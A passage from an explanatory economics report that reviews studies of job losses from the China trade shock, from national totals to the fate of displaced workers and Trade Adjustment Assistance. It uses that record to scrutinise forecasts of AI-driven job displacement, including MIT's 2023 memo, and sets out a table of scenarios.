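The Stanford summary calls this a net gain in US employment, but the estimate, like Autor's, compares commuting zones and can't establish a national total. It is also too large to be one. The country had about 132 million jobs outside farming in 2000, and 1.27 percent of that is nearly 1.7 million a year, or roughly 12 million by 2007. Actual employment rose by about 6 million, so a national gain of 12 million would mean that without Chinese imports the United States would have lost some 6 million jobs over those seven years. The estimate is evidence that access to cheap inputs helped some areas much more than others.

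Exports are another possible offset. Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019), in *US exports and employment*, compared the jobs that Chinese imports eliminated between 1991 and 2011 with the jobs that growing American exports created. They found a net gain of 379,000 jobs when comparing industries, but a net loss of 68,000, with wide uncertainty, when comparing commuting zones. To separate foreign demand from changes inside the United States, they used the export growth of eight other rich countries, reasoning that foreign buyers who wanted more goods from those countries probably wanted more American goods too.

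This study covers American exports to the whole world, although Winship describes it as a study of exports to China. Customers in growing markets such as Mexico or India would have bought many of those goods even if China had not become a major exporter. The result is therefore relevant to whether trade in general cost jobs, but it does little to show that the China shock created jobs to replace those it destroyed.

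The study's working paper, *US Exports and Employment* (2017), estimates that exports added 324,000 more jobs than Chinese imports eliminated from 1991 to 1999, and that imports eliminated 642,000 more jobs than exports added from 1999 to 2007. The balance over two decades therefore depends on gains that came before the worst losses, too early to provide jobs for workers laid off in the 2000s.

Feenstra and Sasahara (2018), in *The 'China Shock', Exports and U.S. Employment*, show how much the estimated effect of trade on U.S. jobs depends on which trade is counted. They estimate a loss of 2.0 million jobs to Chinese imports between 1995 and 2011. After adding American exports of goods to all countries, they found a net gain of 1.7 million. When they also counted goods imported from all other countries, they found that trade reduced the demand for labor. Including services changed the result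 to an increase.

### Models of the whole economy

Economists usually estimate the missing intercept with a *general-equilibrium model*. They write equations for how firms buy from one another, how prices and wages respond, and how readily workers change jobs or move. They fit the equations to data, simulate the economy with and without China's growth, and compare total employment. This gives a national figure directly, but the figure depends on assumptions about how the economy adjusts as well as on the data.

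Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, built such a model with more than a thousand American labor markets, each a combination of a state and an industry. Workers could not move freely between them. In their simulation, the China shock eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs, or 16 percent of the decline from 2000 to 2007. The country gained overall, though some markets lost. AEI notes that total employment also rose. As cheap imports reduced the cost of living and of business inputs, other industries added more jobs than manufacturing lost.

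These estimates have also changed. An earlier version, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (2015), estimated a loss of about a million manufacturing jobs. In *Identifying Chinese Supply Shocks*, Fischer, Herkenhoff and Sauré (2021) reran the published model with two measures of Chinese competition and a different scaling, and found losses of 220,000 and 380,000. The range of 220,000 to a million is nearly as wide as the range among studies that compare places. The finding that total employment rose also depends on workers moving into growing industries, which economists had previously been too optimistic about.

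Fischer and colleagues also estimate the weakest number in Autor's calculation, the share of import growth due to changes in China, which Autor and colleagues put at 48 percent. Using exports by China's competitors to separate Chinese gains from rising demand, they attribute to China about half of the growth in its exports to the United States in the 1990s, and about four-fifths from 2000 to 2007. Replacing 48 percent with four-fifths raises Autor's 982,000 to about 1.6 million. It also raises the 440,000 that follows from Borusyak's correction to about 730,000, which partly offsets that correction.

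### What each side defends

Winship argues that researchers measured differences between places, but the public took the results as a finding about the whole country. Winship does not claim to have refuted the original research and says it should inform policy, but calls the debate "unduly alarmist" given such mixed evidence. Winship also observes that the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019, with no obvious break when the imports arrived. But the later average combines a steep fall before 2010 with a partial recovery in the number of factory jobs afterward, so it could hide a shock confined to the first ten years.

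Heckman and Fang (2025), a Nobel laureate and another economist, go further in their *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Real Story of the 'China Shock'*. They argue that Chinese imports moved jobs instead of eliminating them, with service jobs on the coasts replacing factory jobs in the Midwest and South, and that consumers gained an estimated $411,000 for every factory job lost. Their evidence for a national gain in jobs includes the 1.27 percent figure, so they infer a national effect from local results, which they criticize others for doing. The consumer gain is a real benefit, but it measures purchasing power, not whether displaced workers found other jobs.

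Autor and colleagues concede the main methodological point, but not that the local damage was small. In *We Warned About the First China Shock*, Autor and Hanson (2025) point to Martinsville, Virginia, and High Point, North Carolina, once known for sweatshirts and furniture. They write that such places are growing again, but mostly in low-wage industries, and that the workers who lost the factory jobs have not recovered.

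Heckman and Fang agree that factory jobs fell steeply in exposed places, that most displaced workers did not move, and that many who lost good jobs struggled. They mainly dispute the national total and how much weight to give other people's gains.

### Would the jobs have gone anyway?

Every estimate compares what happened with a world in which Chinese imports did not surge, which requires an assumption about who would have made goods such as toys instead. Winship suggests that Vietnam and other low-wage countries would have supplied many of them. Manufacturers might also have automated faster, or moved plants from one American region to another, as they had been doing for decades. If so, blocking Chinese imports would have saved fewer jobs than the estimates imply.

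*Globalization and the China Shock*, a critique in *Econ Journal Watch*, also points out that imports from China tend to rise and fall with imports from other countries, so a method that follows only Chinese goods may attribute some of the others' effects to China. Autor and colleagues' strongest evidence against this is China's rising share of American manufacturing imports from low-income countries. That rise supports their view that China was the main source of the competition, but it is also consistent with Winship's argument. The countries that lost share might have sold more without China in the market, though the trade data do not show how much more.

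It is also difficult to separate jobs lost to trade from jobs lost to automation. Heckman and Fang cite an estimate that industrial robots eliminated 360,000 to 670,000 American jobs between 1990 and 2007, and another that productivity growth accounted for about 88 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost in the 2000s. The robot estimate doesn't conflict with the China estimates, because both causes could have operated at once. The 88 percent estimate would conflict with them if productivity growth were independent of trade, but Pierce and Schott found that the tariff change pushed American manufacturers toward production that used less labor. When a firm buys machines because Chinese rivals have undercut it, its productivity rises, so the 88 percent includes jobs that disappeared because of imports.

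These questions matter most to someone judging whether a tariff would have worked. A benchmark for AI should measure how many people an abrupt change displaced and what happened afterward, even if some of their jobs would have disappeared later from another cause. Timing matters because a factory that shrinks over 20 years can lose many of its workers to retirement.

### A range for the benchmark

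A defensible range for job losses in manufacturing alone from 2000 to 2007 is about 450,000 to 1 million. Borusyak's correction and the published Caliendo model fall near the bottom, and Autor's 982,000 is at the top. Bloom's data imply a loss in the upper half of the range, but they cover ten years and include some jobs that changed category without disappearing. The popular estimate of 1.5 to 2 million requires both a larger local effect and a larger Chinese share of import growth, and the evidence for the larger effect is weaker than the evidence for the larger share.

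Estimates of the net national job loss from trade with China between 1999 and 2011 range from roughly zero to about 2 million. The low estimate depends mainly on models in which workers move to growing industries, because studies that compare places can't establish that the national loss was near zero. The high estimate assumes that trade with China created no jobs beyond those such studies detect, and Acemoglu and colleagues' own stricter comparison lowers it to about 1.3 million.

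The bottom of that range is the benchmark for whether AI will reduce the total number of jobs in the country. It implies that a large shock can leave national employment about where it would have been, though with different people working in different places. The top is the benchmark for how many jobs will disappear from the occupations and towns that AI hits. Even the top figure, 2 million, is a net loss, so the number of people displaced was probably higher. Comparing a forecast of AI layoffs with the bottom of the range will make AI look unprecedented, and comparing a forecast of national unemployment with the top will make it look mild.

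## How long the damage lasted, for places and for people

Chinese imports stopped growing around 2010, but the damage lasted longer. By 2019, the places that lost factories had more than replaced the jobs, though their employment rates were still lower than elsewhere. The former factory workers did worse than the places did, because most of the new jobs went to other people.

### After the imports leveled off

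The 2010s are a fair test of whether places recover, because competition from China had stopped growing, though it had not gone away. China's share of American manufacturing imports barely moved between 2010 and 2018. Chinese firms might have kept up the pressure by shifting production to poorer neighbors, but Autor and colleagues found in their 2021 paper that Bangladesh and the lower-income countries of Southeast Asia, including Vietnam, raised their share of those imports only from 2.6 to 3.8 percent.

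The economists measured each commuting zone's exposure once, from the growth of Chinese imports between 2000 and 2012 relative to the size of each product's American market. Then they compared the change in employment across zones over 18 periods, which all began in 2001 and ended in successive years from 2002 to 2019. If exposed zones had been recovering, the gap between them and other zones would have been smaller in the periods that ended later.

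The loss of manufacturing jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports kept growing until the mid-2010s. For each extra percentage point of import growth, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job was 1.45 percentage points lower by 2007, 1.90 points lower by 2015 and 1.79 points lower by 2019. Import growth in the average commuting zone was 0.89 points per decade, which implies a loss of 1.59 points by 2019. That estimate uses records that count jobs, while Census surveys, which count people, give 1.49 points. Autor and colleagues report the midpoint, 1.54.

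Most of this loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate. For every 100 factory jobs that an exposed zone lost relative to other zones, about 86 fewer of its residents had any job. Autor and colleagues use 86 to summarize two estimates, 97 from job records and 74 from surveys. In the job records, hiring outside manufacturing offset almost none of the loss, and the small gain in the surveys is too uncertain to rely on.

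Few people left the exposed areas. By 2019, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure had lost about 3.9 percent more of its 25-to-39-year-olds than a zone at the 25th percentile. The number of foreign-born residents also fell, but the native-born population as a whole hardly changed. Even counting government payments, income per head grew 1.8 points less in the more exposed zone.

Government payments per head grew faster in the exposed zones, by about 2.7 points based on the paper's estimate. (The paper prints 1.81 because it multiplies a test statistic instead of the estimate.) Most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, which people of working age can generally receive only if a disability keeps them from working. Spending on programs for poor households barely changed. The main federal support therefore went to people who had stopped working, and it did little to return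 anyone to work.

### Coal country and the Great Recession

Autor and colleagues applied the same method to two other shocks to find out whether such slow recovery was unusual. One was the decline of American coal mines, which employed 263,600 people in 1979 and 80,400 in 2000. Employment rates in the coal zones kept falling behind until 2003 and were still lower in 2019, although the 2019 estimate is imprecise. Pay per worker was also lower. Population did not fall noticeably until about 25 years after the decline began.

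Coal country followed much the same path as the furniture towns, but on a far smaller scale. Only about a third of commuting zones had any coal jobs in 1980. The decline of coal lowered the average zone's employment rate by about 0.04 percentage points, compared with 1.55 for Chinese imports.

After the Great Recession, by contrast, the zones with the most vulnerable industries fell furthest behind in 2009, but by 2016 the gap had shrunk by more than two-thirds. It then widened again, and in 2019 the employment rate in a zone with an average-sized shock was still 1.66 percentage points lower than it would have been without the shock. Many of these zones had an unsustainable construction boom before 2006, so a full return to the earlier level was unlikely. Their populations also grew faster than those of other places after 2016, which lowers the employment rate but does not suggest decline.

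A recession cuts spending, and employers hire again when spending returns. Cheaper imports and falling demand for coal removed the reason to employ people in those places. If AI permanently takes over a kind of work, coal and Chinese imports are better guides than the recession to how long a place would suffer. The zones the recession hit hardest also tended to be the ones exposed to Chinese imports, so some of the slow recovery that economists attribute to imports may have been due to the recession.

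### Few graduates, or too few industries

North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of zones most exposed to Chinese imports after 2000. In North Hickory, 43 percent of working-age people had a manufacturing job and 16 percent had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh-Cary, the figures were 17 and 34 percent. Autor and colleagues used such contrasts to test two explanations for why some places did not recover.

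One explanation for the lasting damage is that places with few graduates had little to attract growing industries. The economists split commuting zones at the national median for the share of graduates. In the less-educated zones, each point of import growth lowered the manufacturing employment rate by 1.74 points and the overall rate by 2.47 points, so local employers outside manufacturing cut jobs as well. The working-age population did not shrink.

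In the better-educated zones, the overall employment rate eventually rose, and the loss of income per head had disappeared by about 2016. Much of this improvement came from people leaving. Each point of import growth reduced the working-age population of these zones by about 9 percent by 2019, and departures raised the employment rate more than new jobs did. A zone's employment rate can therefore improve without much benefit to the residents who lost work.

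The other explanation is narrow specialization. When a town's suppliers, skills and customers all serve one industry, the loss of a few large plants weakens the rest. To measure specialization, Autor and colleagues squared each industry's share of local employment and added the squares, so a zone with a single industry scores 1 and a zone with ten equal industries scores 0.1. The job losses were concentrated in zones with high scores, but the estimates are so uncertain that for most years they could not rule out equal effects in high- and low-scoring zones.

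The evidence for the education explanation is stronger, but low education is hard to separate from reliance on manufacturing. Of the 38 zones with the greatest estimated damage, 33 had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing and 33 had a graduate share below 20 percent. Most had both disadvantages, and comparing zones can't show that more graduates would have protected them. Falling house prices may also have kept people in place by making homes harder to sell and lowering rents. State labor law does not seem to have mattered, since the damage was just as bad in states with lower minimum wages or "right-to-work" laws, which limit unions' power to collect fees.

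### Following the workers instead of the towns

A town's employment figures for 2000 and 2019 cover partly different people. Someone aged 46 in 2000 was 65 by 2019, and someone aged 10 was 29 and perhaps working. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed the original workers from job to job for two decades, using payroll records from 43 states linked to census and tax data.

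The figures here are for a commuting zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average, measured relative to an average zone. By 2010 the more exposed zone had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its initial working-age population, and by 2019 the loss was 1.4 percent, or about one factory job in seven. Employers outside manufacturing had replaced about 60 percent of the loss by 2010. They then hired much faster, and by 2019 they had added jobs equal to 3.5 percent of the initial working-age population, for a net gain of 2.1 percent.

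The zone's employment rate was nevertheless 1.4 points lower in 2010 and about 1 point lower in 2019, because its population had grown faster than its jobs. The economists' main estimate is that its working-age population grew 5 percent more than the average zone's, but the figure fell to 3 percent when they allowed for the zones' earlier growth.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which found no growth outside manufacturing and a slight fall in population. Some of the conflict comes from how the two studies count jobs. The 2021 paper divided jobs by the current population, so job growth that only matched population growth counted as no gain. But the studies also disagree about population, and they use different controls. The 2021 comparison controlled for each zone's initial share of immigrants and graduates, among other things, while the main 2025 comparison controlled only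 for region and the size of the manufacturing sector. Exposed zones may have grown partly for reasons unrelated to trade.

The evidence that exposed places "more than recovered" is therefore weaker than the evidence that their manufacturing jobs did not return. The 2025 estimate of the 2019 gap in employment rates is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence that rates were still depressed that year comes mainly from the 2021 paper.

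The worker records show who took the new jobs. Of the 3.5 points of growth outside manufacturing, 2.4 came from people who were under 18 in 2000. Adults with no recorded job in 2000, many of them immigrants who arrived later, added about another point to total employment. US-born Hispanic workers, Asian immigrants, women and graduates gained jobs disproportionately. Former factory workers who moved to other local industries contributed 0.2 points, about 6 percent of the growth in those industries.

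More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, followed by shops and restaurants. About 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of national earnings, and only 6 percent was in the top third. Autor and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this pattern arose partly because older workers stayed and retired, and their Social Security and Medicare benefits paid for nurses, clinics and shops.

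### What became of the factory workers

Workers in exposed zones became less likely to leave for a job elsewhere, although moving was supposed to be a main way to escape the damage. Fewer people also moved in to work, which reduced local employment by about twice as much as the drop in departures increased it.

To isolate the people most directly affected, the economists followed everyone who had a manufacturing job in 2000. By 2010, the share still employed was about 1 percentage point lower in the exposed zone than in the average one, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. By then, workers in the exposed zone were less likely than those in the average zone to work in local manufacturing or to have a job elsewhere, and about 2.5 points more likely to work for a local employer outside manufacturing.

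The closing of the gap doesn't show that older workers recovered, because the economists removed people from the count when they turned 65. The 2019 figure therefore covers only people who were 45 or younger in 2000, and more than half of manufacturing workers that year were 40 or older. Someone who lost a factory job at 55 and never worked again counted as a loss until 65, then dropped out of the data.

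Finding another job also often did not restore a worker's earlier career. Workers who had started in the bottom or middle third of earnings were less likely to reach the top third, even if they were middle earners who stayed in manufacturing. Many workers from industries that pay well for a given level of skill ended up in industries that do not. The highest earners had nearly caught up by 2019. Autor and colleagues sorted workers into thirds instead of tracking their pay in dollars, so the results show that many still ranked lower two decades later, but not how much income they had lost.

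More than half of the long decline in factory employment came from fewer young people entering manufacturing, mainly among those without degrees, so layoffs explain less of it than people often assume. A plant could keep its older workers while it stopped hiring young ones.

### What Trade Adjustment Assistance achieved

The U.S. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to give income support and retraining to workers who lost jobs to imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes the program's history. Officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in its first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, cut the benefits in 1981, and expanded the program again in 2002 and 2009. It let the program lapse in 2022, and only workers approved before then can still receive help.

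During the China shock, laid-off workers had to petition the Labor Department as a group for aid, and an investigator decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs. Approved workers could get about two years of training, worth around $10,000 a year, and extended unemployment payments of about $15,000 a year while they trained.

For decades evaluators found little benefit from Trade Adjustment Assistance. The best-known assessment, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), compared participants with similar unemployed people who did not take part. After four years participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, and by some measures were slightly ahead. But they had lost so much income while training that the program cost society a net $53,802 per participant.

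The evaluators acknowledged two weaknesses in that comparison. The participants had lost their jobs just before the Great Recession, so many finished training when few employers were hiring, while the comparison group had looked for work earlier. Those who chose to enroll may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the data did not capture, such as having worse prospects to begin with.

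Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoids the second weakness by comparing workers whose cases went to lenient Labor Department investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, and which one handled a case was close to random, so the comparison is much like an experiment. Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers and found that those with approved cases gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while training but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. A 2022 Census Bureau version of the paper reports the same gain.

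The benefit faded, and by the tenth year approved workers earned no more per year than the others. Hyman attributes this to short courses in skills that soon went out of date, since the benefit faded only in states where training was brief. In areas with high unemployment, approved workers were also about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 50 points more likely to change industry. The program therefore made it easier for the workers it reached to make adjustments that most displaced workers failed to make on their own.

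Workers aged 50 or over could instead take the program's wage insurance, which paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years and required no training, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more, about $18,000 more over four years by Leibenluft's account. The extra tax revenue more than covered the cost.

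It is harder to judge how many of the affected workers the program reached. Leibenluft compares the 130,000 workers it covered each year from 2004 to 2006 with the estimate of up to 2 million jobs lost to China, which sets a yearly number against a total. At that rate, the program would have covered about 900,000 people in seven years, close to the 982,000 manufacturing jobs that Autor and colleagues attributed to Chinese imports from 2000 to 2007. This second comparison overstates the program's reach, because the program also covered workers displaced by imports from other countries, and because more people lost jobs than the net figure implies.

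The larger gap was between the workers who were eligible for help and those who used it. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Places received even less help. A program for towns hurt by trade with Mexico and Canada took more than three years to start paying out and had less than $45 million to spend. A broader community program, passed in 2009, had ended by 2012.

Before workers could get the program's help, investigators had to decide whether imports had caused their layoffs, and the delays and refusals kept help from many people who needed it. AI could affect jobs in nearly every industry, so Leibenluft recommends avoiding this problem by giving most support to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. That seems right for practical reasons, because an investigator would have little evidence about whether AI caused the layoffs at a company that reorganized around new software, missed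 its sales target and laid off a tenth of its staff.

### "As long-lasting as the China shock"

The phrase can mean three very different things when applied to AI. Suppose for illustration that 2026 corresponds to 2001, when China joined the WTO and its exports took off.

If the phrase refers to the shock itself, AI would displace more workers each year until about 2035 and then level off. This is the weakest part of the analogy. China's surge ended largely because its causes, such as the move from farms to factories, could happen only once. AI has no obvious one-time cause of this kind, and the growth could stop earlier or continue for much longer. The evidence on recovery from the China shock begins when the shock stopped growing, so it offers little guidance on how places and workers would adjust if AI kept taking over new tasks.

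If the phrase refers to places, the exposed ones would be short of jobs until the late 2030s, then regain the number they had lost, mostly in lower-paid services. Their employment rates could still be lower in 2044. A town could have recovered its jobs by 2040 while many of the people laid off in 2030 were still out of work. This reading also assumes that AI hits some places much harder than others. If it does not, there may be no depressed towns, however many people lose their jobs.

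If AI displacement followed the China record, the damage to workers would last for most of a career. Someone who is 48 in 2026 would probably spend the years until 2044, when they would be 66, in a lower-paid job or none. Younger workers would mostly find employment again, but many would not return to the kind of job they lost. The analogy is strongest here, because people who lose good jobs tend to earn less for years whatever the cause. The size of the loss could still differ for office workers with degrees, who fared better than others when Chinese imports arrived.

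None of the three covers the young people employers never hired. They accounted for more than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment, and could matter just as much if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. Payroll records can't identify people who would have been hired but weren't, so the China evidence gives no estimate of how long the harm to them lasted.

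## Turning the China shock into an estimate for AI

The China record shows how displaced workers fared over two decades. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to say how many workers AI will displace and how quickly. One of the first attempts was MIT's *Preliminary Estimated Workforce Effects of Automation from AI*, a two-page memo that the university's Shaping the Future of Work initiative wrote in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The method is simple, and most later estimates follow some version of it:

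> jobs lost per year = exposed workers × share who lose their jobs ÷ years taken

### How the memo reached 1.6 to 3.2 million

The MIT researchers began with a published ranking of occupations by exposure to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They kept 43 occupational groups that scored high on exposure and had few complex tasks, including clerks, loan officers, telemarketers and title examiners. About 12.8 million people held those jobs, a little under 9 percent of the workforce. The researchers then assumed that 13 to 25 percent of the jobs would disappear over 20 years or more:

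> 12.8 million × 0.13 ≈ 1.7 million
>
> 12.8 million × 0.25 = 3.2 million

They published the range as 1.6 to 3.2 million, or 1 to 2 percent of American employment.

The loss rate matters as much as the number of exposed workers, but the memo devotes one sentence to it. The researchers call the rate conservative and attribute it to findings on manufacturing automation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2022 study is mainly about how automation widened wage gaps, and the memo doesn't show how the researchers got from it to 13 or 25 percent.

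The memo's separate wage estimate also uses 25 percent, as the assumed share of tasks that AI takes over in the affected occupations. If the job loss rate has the same origin, the researchers assumed an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks also loses a quarter of its workers. An employer could cut staff in that proportion, but it could also keep them and take on more work, or give them other duties.

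The wage estimate treats differences in logarithms as percentages, which overstates large falls. The researchers multiplied the 25 percent by the effect Acemoglu and Restrepo had found, a fall of 1.31 to 1.86 in the logarithm of wages, and reported that exposed groups could lose 33 to 47 percent of their pay relative to others. Converted correctly, the range is 28 to 37 percent.

None of these inputs comes from the China shock, which the researchers used only afterward, to give readers a sense of scale. It would be hard to take the loss rate from the China record, because Autor and colleagues measured jobs lost per $1,000 of imports per worker. Nobody knows how to convert AI's effect on a job, such as taking over a quarter of a paralegal's tasks, into an equivalent dollar amount of imports.

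The nearest substitute is a crude average across all manufacturing. Defensible estimates put manufacturing job losses from the China shock between 2000 and 2007 at about 450,000 to 1 million, or 3 to 6 percent of the 17.1 million factory jobs in 2000. Applying that rate to the memo's 12.8 million workers gives roughly 340,000 to 750,000 lost jobs, less than half the memo's figures. But the average includes workers who made things China hardly exported, and the rate was much higher among makers of dresses or furniture. A loss rate depends on who counts as exposed, and the two shocks have no common definition of exposure.

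### "Less than half" and "comparable"

The memo describes the expected AI losses as "less than half" of the China shock's impact on American manufacturing on its first page, and as possibly "comparable" to the China shock on its second. Both comparisons use the same range of 1.6 to 3.2 million expected job losses from AI and the same estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs lost to the China shock from 1999 to 2011.

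If we compare total job losses, only "comparable" can be right, because the lowest AI figure is two-thirds of the highest China figure and the highest AI figure is 1.6 times the lowest China figure. The first statement is even less accurate if "on US manufacturing" is taken literally. Only about half of the China losses were in manufacturing, and the memo's AI losses are between 1.6 and 3.2 times that half.

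Spread over 20 years, the AI losses come to 80,000 to 160,000 jobs a year. The China losses, spread over 12 years, come to about 170,000 to 200,000 a year. "Less than half" is therefore right for annual losses at the low end of the AI range, but at the high end AI would eliminate nearly as many jobs a year as the China shock did. The researchers may have meant something like this annual comparison, though they also wrote that the two shocks would have similar timing.

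The comparison also sets a gross figure for AI against a net one for China. The researchers acknowledge that theirs is gross and rightly add that many of the people affected will find new work, but re-employment doesn't make the figure net. If a laid-off loan officer fills an existing vacancy at an insurer, AI has still eliminated one job and created none. A net figure would need an estimate of the jobs that AI creates, which the memo doesn't include. Because the China total is net, imports probably displaced more people than it shows.

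Comparing gross losses with gross losses, or net with net, would make the AI losses smaller relative to the China losses. If the gross China losses were twice the net ones, the memo's AI losses would be a third to four-fifths as large as the gross China losses. The memo's first page may therefore be closer to the truth than its arithmetic suggests, but the memo doesn't include the numbers needed to show this.

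### What the researchers thought AI could not do

The memo's total is modest because the MIT researchers left out most white-collar work. One larger estimate put the number of exposed workers at about 23 million, and the consulting firm McKinsey's range was 22 to 52 million. The researchers rejected both as guides to job loss because they judged that generative AI could not handle all the social parts of work and was poorly suited to the non-routine parts of many office jobs. They acknowledged that this might change.

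The assumption about non-routine work no longer holds. AI systems now write software, analyze data and draft reports, none of which is repetitive in the memo's sense. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a report from Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University's Fletcher School, ranks writers, computer programmers and web designers as the occupations most at risk. The MIT filter for repetitive tasks was likely to exclude jobs like these. The report estimates that AI could eliminate more than half the jobs in each of the three occupations.

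The assumption about social work was already doubtful in 2023. The memo's own list of the most vulnerable occupations includes customer service representatives, telemarketers and interviewers, who talk to people for a living. Jobs done in person, such as nursing assistant, still rank low on most such lists, but mainly because the work is physical.

The memo's estimate depends heavily on its filter. At the same loss rates, the pools the memo rejected would produce a loss of 3.0 to 5.8 million with 23 million exposed workers, and 6.8 to 13 million with McKinsey's upper figure of 52 million.

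### The China rate in today's economy

A shock that eliminated the same share of jobs as the China shock would eliminate more jobs today, because the United States has more of them. It had about 132 million payroll jobs in 2000. In October 2026, it had about 159 million, of which 136.0 million were private and 23.3 million were government jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The total barely changed in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Increasing the China shock's 170,000 to 200,000 lost jobs a year by a fifth gives about 200,000 to 240,000 a year, or 2.4 to 2.9 million over twelve years.

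The rescaled China shock is very small compared with ordinary turnover, as EIG's comparison also found. American employers laid off or fired 21.2 million people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). A year of the rescaled shock equals about four days of those layoffs and firings. Layoffs rose by 223,000 between March and April of 2025, so an ordinary monthly swing can be as large as a year of the shock.

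However, comparing the shock with turnover to make it look small repeats the memo's error of setting a net loss against a gross flow. A net loss should be compared with net job growth, which is far smaller than turnover. In 2025, American employers made 63.0 million hires and recorded 62.8 million departures, including quits and retirements, a difference of about 200,000. A net loss on the scale of the China shock would have offset roughly all of that growth. Payrolls grew faster in the twelve months before October 2026, by an average of 48,000 a month, and a rescaled China shock would have offset 35 to 42 percent of that growth.

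The same 200,000 to 240,000 jobs equal about 1 percent of layoffs and about 100 percent of job growth in a weak year. The second comparison assumes that the losses were national, which critics of the China estimates dispute.

### Why the number of years matters so much

The effect of job losses on current workers depends on how quickly the jobs disappear. The memo's loss of 13 to 25 percent of exposed jobs over 20 years averages 0.65 to 1.25 percent a year. In 2025, about 3.5 million Americans, or roughly 2 percent of all jobs, left their jobs because of retirement, death, disability or a transfer within the same company. If exposed workers leave at a similar rate, employers could shrink these occupations at the memo's pace without laying off anyone. They would leave some vacancies unfilled, and the harm would fall on young people looking for a first job.

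If the same share of jobs disappeared over five years, 2.6 to 5 percent would be lost each year, more than retirement could cover. Employers could also shed jobs by not replacing people who quit. Americans quit 38 million jobs in 2025, but workers are less likely to quit when other employers are cutting the same kind of job. More of the loss would therefore have to come through layoffs, which would make the China evidence on laid-off workers more relevant.

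The table shows how the yearly figure changes with each input. The first count of exposed workers comes from the memo, and the second is the larger estimate that the researchers rejected. The third is the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, from the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*

Two of the three shares come from the memo. The third, 50 percent, comes from a JP Morgan forecast that half of vulnerable American jobs will disappear through automation over 20 years, as reported in the Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025). JP Morgan uses its own definition of a vulnerable job, so applying its forecast to these groups is only an illustration.

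The last three rows come from Digital Planet's index and need no share, because they are already estimates of jobs lost. Digital Planet gives a horizon of two to five years. The 10- and 20-year figures illustrate a slower pace and are not Digital Planet's forecasts.

| Exposed workers | Share displaced | Jobs lost | Per year over 5 years | Per year over 10 years | Per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
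| 12.8 million | 13% | 1.7 million | 333,000 | 166,000 | 83,000 |
| 12.8 million | 25% | 3.2 million | 640,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| 12.8 million | 50% | 6.4 million | 1.3 million | 640,000 | 320,000 |
| 23 million | 13% | 3.0 million | 598,000 | 299,000 | 150,000 |
| 23 million | 25% | 5.8 million | 1.2 million | 575,000 | 288,000 |
| 23 million | 50% | 11.5 million | 2.3 million | 1.2 million | 575,000 |
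| 34.7 million | 13% | 4.5 million | 902,000 | 451,000 | 226,000 |
| 34.7 million | 25% | 8.7 million | 1.7 million | 868,000 | 434,000 |
| 34.7 million | 50% | 17.4 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million | 868,000 |
| Tufts index, slow adoption | Already applied | 2.7 million | 540,000 | 270,000 (illustration) | 135,000 (illustration) |
| Tufts index, median adoption | Already applied | 9.3 million | 1.9 million | 930,000 (illustration) | 465,000 (illustration) |
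| Tufts index, fast adoption | Already applied | 19.5 million | 3.9 million | 2.0 million (illustration) | 975,000 (illustration) |

In the first nine rows, the estimates range from 83,000 to 3.5 million jobs a year, a factor of about 40. The share displaced and the number of years each change the estimate about fourfold, while the number of exposed workers changes it by a factor of 2.7. Most research on AI and jobs has focused on measuring exposure, the input that matters least here.

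Of the 27 yearly figures in those rows, 22 exceed the rescaled China rate of 200,000 to 240,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI figures are gross and the China rate is net. But it does show that AI could match the China shock without extreme assumptions. If the exposed group is the memo's 12.8 million, AI would match the shock by displacing about 9 percent of them in five years, or 34 percent in twenty. If the group is 34.7 million, displacing about 3 percent in five years, or 13 percent in twenty, would be enough.

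The benchmark can contribute little more to a forecast than a size to compare AI against. Anyone with a view on what share of workers AI will displace, and how fast, can say whether it will exceed the China shock. The China record doesn't contain either number for AI. The shock's twelve-year length reflects how long Chinese factories took to catch up and how quickly Congress and the WTO opened trade, and the share of workers displaced depended on which goods those factories learned to make cheaply.

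Dividing a total evenly across the years also hides the years with the heaviest losses. Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese imports eliminated about 55,000 manufacturing jobs a year in the 1990s and 140,000 a year from 2000 to 2007. The average over the whole period, 90,000 a year, is close to neither rate. AI job losses could be similarly concentrated. If half of the memo's 3.2 million losses came in the middle five of its 20 years, 320,000 jobs would be lost in each of those years, twice the average.

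### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

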